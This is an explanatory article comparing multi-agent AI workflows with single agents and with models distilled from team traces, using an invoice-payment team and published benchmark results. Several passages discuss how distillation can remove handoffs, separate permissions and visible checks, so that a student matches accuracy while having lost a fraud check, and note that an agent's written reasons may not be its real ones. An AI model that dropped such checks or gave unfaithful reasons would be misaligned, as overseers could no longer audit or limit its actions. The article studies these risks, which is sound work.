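# Keeping a multi-agent AI workflow external or distilling it into a single model

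## What is the choice between a team of agents and a single distilled model?

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop in which the model processes the current situation, chooses an action such as a database query, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Developers often divide a larger task among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools, that send each other written messages. Researchers call such a team a multi-agent system or multi-agent workflow. Teams tend to be slow and expensive, partly because each agent has to process the others' messages. Developers therefore also transfer what the team can do to a single agent, either by training a model on records of the team's work or by giving one agent the team's tools and written instructions. This lasting transfer is called distillation, with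 the team as the teacher and the single agent as the student.

Distillation usually saves time and often money. It can also remove things that people relied on to check the team: the messages between agents, their separate permissions, and their objections to each other's work. The choice is therefore how much of the team to keep running as separate, visible steps once a single agent can do the task.

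### Paying a supplier

Suppose a company uses four agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. A reader extracts the supplier's name, bank account, amount and order number. A matcher compares these with the purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy. A checker looks for signs of fraud, such as a bank account that changed last week. A payer sends the money and is the only agent with the credentials to do so.

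Each of these assignments is a role, and a handoff occurs when, for example, the reader passes its fields to the matcher. The harness is an ordinary program around the agents that decides which one runs next, carries out tool calls and enforces rules, such as preventing the payer from starting until the checker has cleared the invoice. It also keeps the trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one run. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes in the trace any change that an action made in the outside world, because the agent's next observation may not show it. If the bank's server times out during a transfer, the messages contain only an error, even though the money may already have left the account.

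*An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case, a flight-booking team in which a search agent passes the chosen flight to a separate payment agent. It describes a team as a graph in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second receives the first's output. A missing arrow can matter as much as an existing one, because a checker that never receives the matcher's conclusion has to assess the invoice independently.

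Agents with different roles can run on the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent by its model, instructions and tools, and calls a team homogeneous when all its agents run on the same model. It reports that most current teams are homogeneous. If the team in the payment example were homogeneous, the reader, matcher, checker and payer would all call one model and differ only in their instructions, tools and places in the sequence.

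### Where the competence sits

Luo and colleagues write an agent system as

$$A = (M, R, H)$$

where $M$ is the model or models with their learned weights, $R$ is the stock of reusable artifacts (memories, instructions, skill documents, scripts) and $H$ is the harness. Function decides what belongs where, and file format doesn't. A small set of add-on weights saved as its own file still belongs to $M$. A script that the agent can call belongs to $R$, and the logic that determines when the script runs belongs to $H$.

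The rule "check for fraud before paying" could be in $H$, $R$ or $M$. In $H$, it is code that prevents the payer from starting without a clear result from the checker. In $R$, it is a sentence in a document that the agent reads and normally follows. In $M$, it is a tendency produced by training, not written in any sentence or line of code. All three produce the same behaviour on a routine invoice.

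Luo and colleagues count a transfer as distillation only if it has an identifiable teacher, knowledge derived from the teacher's work, and a change in the student that lasts after the teacher is gone. A debate among agents that improves one answer but causes no lasting change doesn't qualify. The change can be in any part of the student, including its harness, so distillation in this broad sense doesn't have to hide the change.

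Much of what distinguishes a team from a single agent, though, is in $H$: the order of steps, the handoffs, the checks, and the rule for settling disagreements. Turning the team into one agent moves some of this into $M$ or $R$. Luo and colleagues use "internalization" for the move into weights and "crystallization" for turning regularities of the harness into a reusable artifact. One of their examples of internalization is MAGDi, which records discussions among several models as graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps and trains a smaller model on the graphs. The smaller model then runs without the discussion or the graphs.

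Internalization saves the agent from looking up a frequent procedure each time, but it makes an exact instruction harder to inspect or update. If the company lowers the amount above which a payment needs a second check, and that rule is in the weights, someone has to retrain the model and test whether it applies the new threshold, rather than just edit a number in the harness or a skill document. Luo and colleagues advise using weights for frequent behaviour that has to be fast, artifacts for knowledge that is exact or likely to change, and the harness for conditions on what the agent may do.

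Their formal account of a good transfer also has a consequence for auditors. They define the competence of a system as its expected score over a range of tasks,

$$\mathrm{Comp}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[u(q, \tau)\right]$$

where $q$ is a task, $\tau$ is the trace that the system produces on it under a fixed budget, and $u$ scores the trace for success and efficient use of resources. The ideal transfer then carries over the least complex knowledge that still gives the student the best achievable competence. Now take a note in which the matcher explains why it accepted a small price difference. If no later step needs the note, it is dead weight under this objective, however much an auditor might want it. A developer can write $u$ so that it rewards such notes. A score for correct payments alone will favour a student that leaves them out.

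### From separate models to a bare answer

Designs range roughly from a full team of agents to a model that only answers. In a full team, each role runs on its own model with its own permissions. The payer might run on one developer's model and the checker on another's, and the bank accepts instructions only from the payer's account. An outsider can inspect every handoff and tool call. They can also use the access list to see who could have sent money, without relying on what any agent wrote.

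The next option is a homogeneous team, which calls one model separately for each role. The harness can keep the same messages, tool calls and access list, so there is just as much to inspect. But the checks deserve less weight, because if the model tends to miss a certain kind of forged invoice, the matcher and the checker may both miss it.

The same model can also play all the roles in one continuous conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes a version in which a program still picks the next role, but adds that role's instructions to a single chat history instead of starting a separate call. This takes less computation because the model can reuse its stored results for text it has already processed (the "KV cache"). The paper sketches a proof that one conversation can produce the same distribution of transcripts as separate calls. The proof assumes that tools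 have deterministic effects, that routing depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, that text generation is either deterministic or uses shared randomness, and that each turn has the same visible context in both set-ups.

The practical version differs slightly from the idealised one because it adds each new role's instructions to the end of the history and keeps everything before them, so a later role also reads the instructions of earlier roles. The payment company therefore gets a complete transcript with every turn labelled by role, but it can't tell from the transcript what the checker would have concluded without first reading the matcher's turn.

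A skill document moves the sequence of roles out of the harness and into text that one agent reads. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) treats a skill as a short description that the agent uses to select it, instructions for carrying it out, and optionally an outside tool. Each role becomes one or more skills, and each handoff becomes an instruction about how to format the output for the next step. In Li's experiments, the whole procedure fits in one call. The single agent writes sections labelled DECOMPOSE, SOLVE and VERIFY in place of a team's decomposer, solver and verifier. People can inspect the skill document and these sections, but no program runs between sections, so nothing outside the model can stop the work if the verification is missing or empty.

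Training can make the written procedure unnecessary. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) convert the runs of multi-agent systems into training examples for one model, which then activates role-playing agents and tool agents within itself as the task requires. A payment model trained this way might write the steps of a reader, a matcher and a checker in turn. An outsider can inspect the role-labelled text and the real tool calls, but can't check them against a written procedure because the procedure is in the model's weights.

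At the far end, the student gives only the answer. In an early example from Meta, *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran methods that call a model several times or have it write out intermediate steps. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to produce the final output directly. This worked for several tasks but failed for others, notably complex mathematical reasoning. If the payment company did the same, it could inspect only the invoice that went in and the decision that came out.

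Over this sequence, the procedure moves from $H$ in the first three designs to $R$ in the skill document and $M$ in the two trained models. Real systems mix these designs. As Luo and colleagues point out, a student can combine learned behaviour with an explicit permission check in its harness, so even an answer-only payment model could have its decisions pass through a program that holds the bank credentials and applies a spending limit. Distillation can also preserve the division of labour between agents. *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (2024) describes using the recorded work of a grounding agent, an execution agent and a review agent, all running on GPT-4, to train a separate open-source agent for each function.

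Some teams can't be replaced by a single agent. Li argues that a single agent with skills can reproduce a team exactly only if the team's exchanges can run in sequence without losing information, its agents depend only on a shared history, and they all use the same model. Pipelines and loops between a writer and a critic meet these conditions, but debates between opponents, independent parallel attempts and agents with private information don't. If the checker works from a confidential list of suppliers under investigation that the other agents must not see, putting all the roles in one context breaks that confidentiality, even if the payments are the same.

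### Better answers, a usable record, limits on authority

A company might want a team of agents for any of three reasons. Several agents may get more invoices right than one. The team may leave a record that lets an outsider work out what happened. Dividing the work may also limit authority, so that no single agent can both approve an invoice and pay it. Evidence that a team provides one of these benefits is very little evidence that it provides the others, though people often argue for or against teams as if the three always occurred together.

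Most of the experimental evidence concerns the accuracy of answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) compared a single model with planning, reflection and debate workflows and found that more structure did not consistently improve reasoning. It tested a small, seven-billion-parameter model, so the ranking might differ with a stronger one. Even if the finding holds everywhere, it concerns how many invoices the company gets right and is not a reason to give the checker the payer's credentials.

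A team of agents can leave very little record of its work, so any claim about that record needs its own evidence. In the debate set-up of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the prompt tells each debater to think "in private" and output only the final answer. The critic has to find flaws in an opponent's answer but outputs only an improved answer, and the judge outputs the one it prefers. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but if the payment team ran on such prompts, its trace would show that the checker changed "pay" to "hold" but not why. A single agent that writes down each comparison might give an auditor more information, though its written reasons may not be the real ones.

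Authority depends mostly on who holds the credentials and what the harness blocks. A full record doesn't stop a bad payment, but a spending limit can, even when nobody can read the agent's reasoning. Accuracy tests can miss the loss of such a limit. Li calls the conversion from team to skills faithful because accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the team's on three benchmarks, but on the programming benchmark "accuracy" meant only that the code was syntactically valid. Luo and colleagues describe the general problem that when every test case passes verification, agreement between teacher and student is weak evidence that the student would still block an unsafe action. A distilled payment agent could match the team on a thousand honest invoices even if it had lost the fraud check, so the company would have to test it with a fraudulent invoice to find out.

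## Does a team do better work than one agent with the same budget?

A team makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra calls can raise accuracy even when the agents never communicate. For example, you can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. So if a team outscores one agent that answers once, the gain could come from collaboration or just from the extra computation.

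Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers one agent could write for the price of a debate, counted in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest messages, the number is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where $r$ is the length of an answer divided by the length of prompt and answer together. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, $k$ is 20. A fair test would therefore compare that debate with a vote among 20 separate answers. Evaluations often compare it with a single one.

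The same paper audits nine published studies. Eight of them compared teams with single agents that had several samples or a matched budget. The teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and their average was lower in each of the eight studies. Results from Choi and colleagues show that the outcome can depend on what the team is compared with. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the debaters' own first answers, so the discussion took extra computation and lowered accuracy.

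### One conversation that plays every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests more directly whether the agents need to be separate. It has one model play each role in turn within a single chat history, which keeps the team's steps and removes only the separation. Roles can still use tools, because the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the history. When the history gets too long, the harness can replace part of it with a summary.

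Reusing stored ("cached") results can save a lot of computation. Suppose an invoice is 2,000 tokens long and each of the four payment agents adds 300. Ignoring the role instructions, separate agents that each read everything so far process 2,000, 2,300, 2,600 and 2,900 tokens, or 9,800 in total. A single conversation with caching processes the invoice and the first three additions once each, for a total of 2,900.

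The paper applies this to workflows from two automatic designers: AFlow, an earlier system, and OneFlow, which the paper introduces. OneFlow starts with a single model call and revises it over 20 rounds. In each round, it selects a promising workflow, one model proposes a change based on that workflow's failures, and a second model trims the proposal to save money. OneFlow then tests the result on a fifth of the dataset and scores it as $\alpha P - \beta C$, where $P$ is performance, $C$ is cost, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the trade-off. OneFlow's workflows tend to have a few agents with long instructions.

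The scores below are percentages, with GPT-4o mini (a small model from 2024) in every role.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
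| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

On a seventh benchmark, TravelPlanner, running the workflow in one conversation also matched using separate agents. The claim of equal quality holds well for OneFlow's workflows, which were designed to run this way, but less well for AFlow's, which lost accuracy on four of the six benchmarks in the table and almost four points on HotpotQA. The workflows seem to help. On MBPP, GPT-4o mini scored 72.6% when it answered directly and 81.4% when it followed OneFlow's steps in one conversation. A single agent can therefore follow steps, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to distil a team.

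The cost results are weaker than they look. Running AFlow's HotpotQA workflow in one conversation cut the estimated cost from \$1.44 to \$0.53. This estimate assumes ideal caching, because OpenAI's API, used to run GPT-4o mini, did not allow control of the cache. In speed tests on an open model, Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's average response time barely changed (55.0 to 53.5 seconds), while OneFlow's rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds and its throughput fell by about 30%.

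The paper's method doesn't extend to teams built from different models, because a model can't reuse another model's cached computation. A pilot team that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5% on DROP, while a workflow that used only Haiku scored 87.5%. The two were about equal on HotpotQA. But an automatic search designed the mixed team, and the authors expect that a carefully designed mixture could do better.

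### Can a message add information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

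$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. Suppose some rule recovers the answer from the messages with a certain error rate. An agent that holds $C$ could write the same messages and apply the same rule, so it can achieve that error rate too, and perhaps a lower one.

In the payment team, the reader might pass on the bank account and amount but omit a footnote saying the supplier has changed its name. The payer can't recover the footnote from the reader's message, but a single agent with the whole invoice could read it.

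The inequality is true, but it concerns only the best possible use of the information and doesn't account for a token budget. An agent's own working notes also derive from its context and so add no information in this sense, yet models often answer better after writing out their steps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, about a similar theorem of his own, that a real model benefits from extra computation on information it already has, and that communication is one way to do that computation. Whether a team beats one agent at 1,000 tokens therefore has to be measured.

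The argument also assumes that the team's messages contain nothing from outside $C$. If the checker can query a fraud database that the single agent can't reach, its message brings new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can add information only if the agents hold private evidence that bears on the answer. That evidence may be useful only in combination. For example, if three agents each hold a random bit and the answer is whether the sum is odd, any two bits reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. Even so, private evidence doesn't guarantee a gain. On Hidden Profile, a task that splits the relevant facts among agents, debate beat a pool of independent answers with a smaller budget but scored below a placebo with mismatched content, and below random guessing among the four options. If the private evidence is just a tool or a file, a developer can often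 give it to the single agent, unless there is a reason to keep it separate.

The last assumption is that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela also consider what happens without it. If the agent effectively works from a degraded version of $C$, a team's messages may preserve more about the answer than that version does. They tested this on Qwen3-30B by replacing some of the context's tokens with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent was ahead of a team working in sequence, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences to the context did not put the team ahead.

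Their main experiment compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several connected facts. The designs were a sequence of steps, parallel subtasks, parallel roles, a debate, and a set of independent answers with a judge. All had the same cap on thinking tokens, the text that a model writes before its answer. Averaged over four models and two datasets, the results for the single agent and two of the teams were:

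| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams lead at 100 tokens, a cap that the authors consider too small for useful reasoning by either design. At 10,000, debate nearly matches the single agent. Results also differ between models in ways the averages don't show. On the harder dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in debate than alone at every cap from 500 tokens up, with 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000. The authors treat such gaps as ties when the confidence intervals overlap, and telling the single agent to analyse the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%. The paper therefore supports the conclusion that a team is rarely worth using in this setting better than it supports the claim in its title.

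The cap was also only a maximum. With a cap of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote roughly half as much visible thinking as a sequence of agents did, although visible text is an imperfect measure of what Gemini computes. If anything, this favours the single agent, which did as well or better while apparently using less of its budget. But the questions involved only text and no tools, and many agents spend most of their time using tools.

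### Parallel and sequential work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks that do involve tools. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The table shows each benchmark's best and worst team score relative to the single agent.

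| Benchmark | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | −39% | −70% |

The traces suggest why the extremes differ. In financial analysis, the agents could examine news, regulatory filings and a company's operations at the same time, while the single agent searched one source after another and covered too little. In PlanCraft, the single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned the recipe lookup and an inventory check to separate agents, even though the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

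It isn't clear that the budgets were equal, however. Kim and colleagues report equal limits on iterations and an equal average of reasoning tokens. But centralized teams took 27.7 turns per task, against 7.2 for the single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token. Since the teams and the single agent had almost identical overall success rates (46.3% and 46.6%), the successes-per-token figure implies that the teams used around three times as many tokens. The gain in financial analysis is large enough to take seriously, but the teams may have used a larger budget to achieve it.

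The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, adding agents only if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a plausible reason for a threshold like this. In the model, each round of discussion corrects a fixed share $a$ of wrong answers and spoils a fixed share $b$ of right ones, so accuracy moves towards $a/(a+b)$. If discussion corrects 20% and spoils 10%, accuracy moves towards about 67%, so a group that starts at 50% improves and a group that starts at 90% gets worse.

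The 45% figure is much less certain. It comes from dividing two regression coefficients. The first, for the number of agents, is 0.040 with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. The second is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. In 15 of 16 further comparisons, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would win, but each comparison used only 20 tasks.

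Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six small or mid-sized models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. Its budget counted only the tokens that the agents wrote, not those they read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so if the budget had counted both, the team would have used most of it on repeated prompts.

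The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database, the error that a separate adviser might have caught.

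This result counts against that particular team, but the team had a serious flaw. Its coordinator planned without seeing the specifications of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it. The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. In one case, switching that model turned a tie into a ten-point win for the team.

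Other comparisons from 2026 find smaller differences. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored 1.5 points more than one agent with the same number of model calls, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). With two to three times the computation, the team tied with the single agent at 73.9%. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for low-cost plans for eight electricity systems. In the base-year tests, the team's plans cost the same as the single agent's for five systems and slightly more for the other three.

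### Sending only some requests to the team

If a team helps on only some requests, a company could use one just for those. In Tran and Kiela's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. Choosing perfectly between the two for each question would have raised accuracy from 33% for the single agent to 39%.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tried two ways of choosing. In routing, a model rates the difficulty of each request, and requests above a threshold go to the team. On a mixture of easy and hard maths problems, this was 2% more accurate than using the team every time, at half the cost. In a cascade, the single agent tries first and the team takes over only if the answer fails a check. The expected cost is

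$$C_{\text{single}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{team}}$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that the single agent gets through the check. A cascade therefore saves money compared with always using the team whenever $C_{\text{single}} < p\,C_{\text{team}}$.

On DS-1000, a set of data science programming tasks, the single agent scored 62.9%, the team 62.3% and the cascade 71.2%. Part of the cascade's gain probably comes from having a second attempt and a way to recognise a bad first one. A second attempt with the same check might also have raised the single agent's score, but the published comparison doesn't include a figure for this.

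The payment company couldn't rely on a cascade, because no quick test shows that an invoice is honest, whereas software often comes with tests. Routing would also be risky, because a good forgery looks like a routine invoice and a difficulty rater could send it to the single agent. The experiments also used models that are now old, and Gao and colleagues found that a team's advantage shrinks with stronger models. On the MBPP programming tasks, the team's original developers reported a 16-point gain with ChatGPT, but the gain was 1.2 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

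### Tasks that still favour a team

On quality alone, the best evidence for using a team comes from research tasks that divide into independent searches, as in Finance Agent. A team may also do better on very hard problems if cost doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues found that a debating team solved 38.3% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, while a single agent solved 25.0%. But the team used 20 times as many tokens, so the result is weak evidence of what one agent could do with the same budget.

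Very long tasks are probably the strongest case for a team that the equal-budget experiments leave out. A single agent's context grows with each step, and small errors add up. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent would complete a thousand steps without error only 37% of the time, even if it never got worse as the context grew. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate agent. However, every handoff can lose something that a later step needs. For a ledger-reconciliation task, the paper estimates the effect of a growing context from how a single agent's performance changes during a run, and the effect of handoffs from paired runs in which the agent either continues or hands over. It then uses both estimates to calculate the task length at which a chain of agents, each doing five steps, should start to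 outperform a single agent. The benefit may come mostly from starting with a short, clean context, which doesn't require agents with different roles.

Processing an ordinary invoice takes a few steps, each dependent on the last, so the payment company shouldn't expect four agents to get more invoices right than one. A team is more likely to help with investigating a suspicious supplier, because separate agents could search company registers, news reports and past payments at the same time.

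## How is a team trained into one model, and how good is the result?

Even when a team gives better answers, a company may not want to pay to run it on every request. It can instead run the team on many tasks in advance, save the traces, and train a single model to produce similar text. For example, the payment company could run its four agents on last year's invoices, for which it now knows the correct decisions, and train one model on the runs that reached those decisions.

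Methods differ mainly in how much of a run the student has to reproduce. In 2024, Yu and colleagues kept only the final output, while MAGDi, at the other extreme, kept the discussion as a graph, including the wrong steps. Later methods mostly turn the run back into ordinary text for the student to imitate. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

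### Recording a debate

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods, with 120 experiments across different teachers, students, training data and methods. The teacher is a debate among five agents that share one model and have no special roles. Each agent first answers alone, then looks for errors in the others' reasoning and revises its own, repeating this until the agents agree or have completed three rounds.

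The debaters ran on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the students had 0.6 to 8 billion. The questions came from three mathematics collections and from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compares each agent's final answer with the known correct one, without checking the reasoning at this stage. A trace that reaches the right answer by a bad argument can therefore pass, as can any bias in the teacher that doesn't change the answer. Among the traces that pass, the authors favour those in which an agent corrects an initial mistake after criticism. They ended up with about 342,000 questions and two million traces.

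For the method that needs several traces per question, they also drop every question that fewer than two agents answered correctly. This removes the cases where dissent was most valuable, in which one agent was right and the other four were wrong.

The filter needs questions with known answers. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes MACA, a framework that works without them. It selects the debate traces that agree with the agents' own consensus and trains the model to prefer them. The paper reports large gains, including 23.7% in accuracy on the MATH benchmark. But if the agents share a mistake, their consensus will contain it, and training will reinforce it. A payment company would run this risk with any type of forgery that its model tends to miss.

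### Three ways to learn from the traces

The simplest method in AgentArk trains the student to reproduce a successful trace and then the answer. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x) + \log p_\theta(y^* \mid r, x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ is the trace, $r_t$ is its token number $t$, $r_{<t}$ is everything in the trace before that token, and $y^*$ is the correct answer. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to a piece of text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The loss is low when the student finds each token of the trace likely, given what came before. The sum covers the reasoning and the last term covers the answer. Without the sum, and without $r$ in the last term, this becomes answer-only training.

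A second method gives the student several solutions to the same question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is prompted to select up to three correct traces that solve the question in different ways, for example by splitting it in a different order, rather than to select the best traces. Training averages the loss over the selected traces.

The third and most elaborate method, process-aware distillation, scores the steps of an argument as well as checking its answer. It first trains a process reward model, $R_\phi$, which reads a reasoning step and outputs a score. This model starts as a copy of the student with a new output layer for the score. At first only the last layers change, so that the model keeps its knowledge of language, and later all of them do. Its loss is

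$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log \frac{e^{s(r_t^+)/\kappa}}{e^{s(r_t^+)/\kappa} + \sum_{r^- \in \mathcal{N}_t} e^{s(r^-)/\kappa}}, \qquad s(r) = \sigma(R_\phi(r))$$

Here $r_t^+$ is a step that fits the consensus of the debate, and $\mathcal{N}_t$ is a set of competing steps $r^-$ from other agents' traces. The function $\sigma$ maps scores to between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small score differences. The loss falls as the consensus step scores further above its competitors. The reward model therefore learns which steps fit the group's conclusion, which isn't quite the same as learning which steps are valid.

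The student then trains against this reward model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes a group of $G$ outputs $o_1, \ldots, o_G$ for the same question, and each output gets an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_\phi(o_i) - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu_R$ is the group's average score, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from that average. If four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training raises the probability of the last two and lowers that of the first two by maximising

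$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $o_i$ under the current student, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once a good output has become $1+\epsilon$ times as likely, increasing its probability further brings no further benefit, which keeps one batch of examples from changing the student too much. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student has moved from a fixed reference version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

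Training a student with eight billion parameters to imitate single traces took about 6 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training it on diverse traces took about 8 hours. Process-aware distillation took about 20 hours on eight H100s, or 160 processor-hours. All three methods also require generating the debates first, which takes the same amount of computation for each.

### How much the students gained

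Luo, Jin and colleagues report that distillation improved a single agent by 4.8% on average, though it still performed slightly worse than the debating team. The improvement averaged 4–6% (at most 30%) on tasks like those in the training data and 1–3% (at most 7%) on other tasks.

The 30% appears to be a relative gain. Gemma-7B, an older model, rose 15 percentage points on the school-level problems in GSM8K, from 51.1% solved to 66.3%. The 7% doesn't fit all the detailed results, because the same model reached 63.4% on GSM8K after process-aware training on medical questions.

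The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each student solved after training on GSM8K. Answer-only training used the correct answers and no team. The traces for the last three columns came from debates among Qwen3-32B agents.

| Student | Before training | Answers only | Single traces | Diverse traces | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
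| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

Answer-only training made four of the five students worse, which fits the failure Yu and colleagues reported on complex mathematics. Process-aware distillation looks safer because it is the only method that improved every student, but diverse traces gave four of them larger gains with about a twentieth of the training resources.

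When students were trained and tested on MedMCQA's medical questions, however, answer-only training roughly matched the best debate-based method for Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B and clearly beat all three debate-based methods for the other students. Gemma-7B, for instance, reached 57.1% with answers alone and at most 50.8% with traces from the Qwen3-32B debates. A team's reasoning may add little here because medical exam questions depend more on recall than on a chain of steps. A company with a large file of correct past decisions should try training on those before it pays for a team to generate traces.

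It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the debate. A student that learns from a larger model would probably improve even if only one copy of that model had written the traces. When Qwen3-8B was both the debater and the student, process-aware distillation raised its GSM8K score by only a quarter of a point, and the other two methods lowered it. Self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own attempts, gained 0.99% on GSM8K, compared with 1.62% for process-aware distillation, so most of the improvement didn't require a team.

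Results with other teachers support the same conclusion. When the teacher was AgentVerse, an existing multi-agent framework, students improved by at most 0.36 points, which is about five more correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The authors also report gains from a teacher whose agents answer independently and never communicate. Adding debaters helped little. The student with 0.6 billion parameters got no benefit from more than five agents and sometimes did worse with 10 or 20, perhaps because it couldn't learn from such varied traces. Qwen3-8B kept improving with more agents, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

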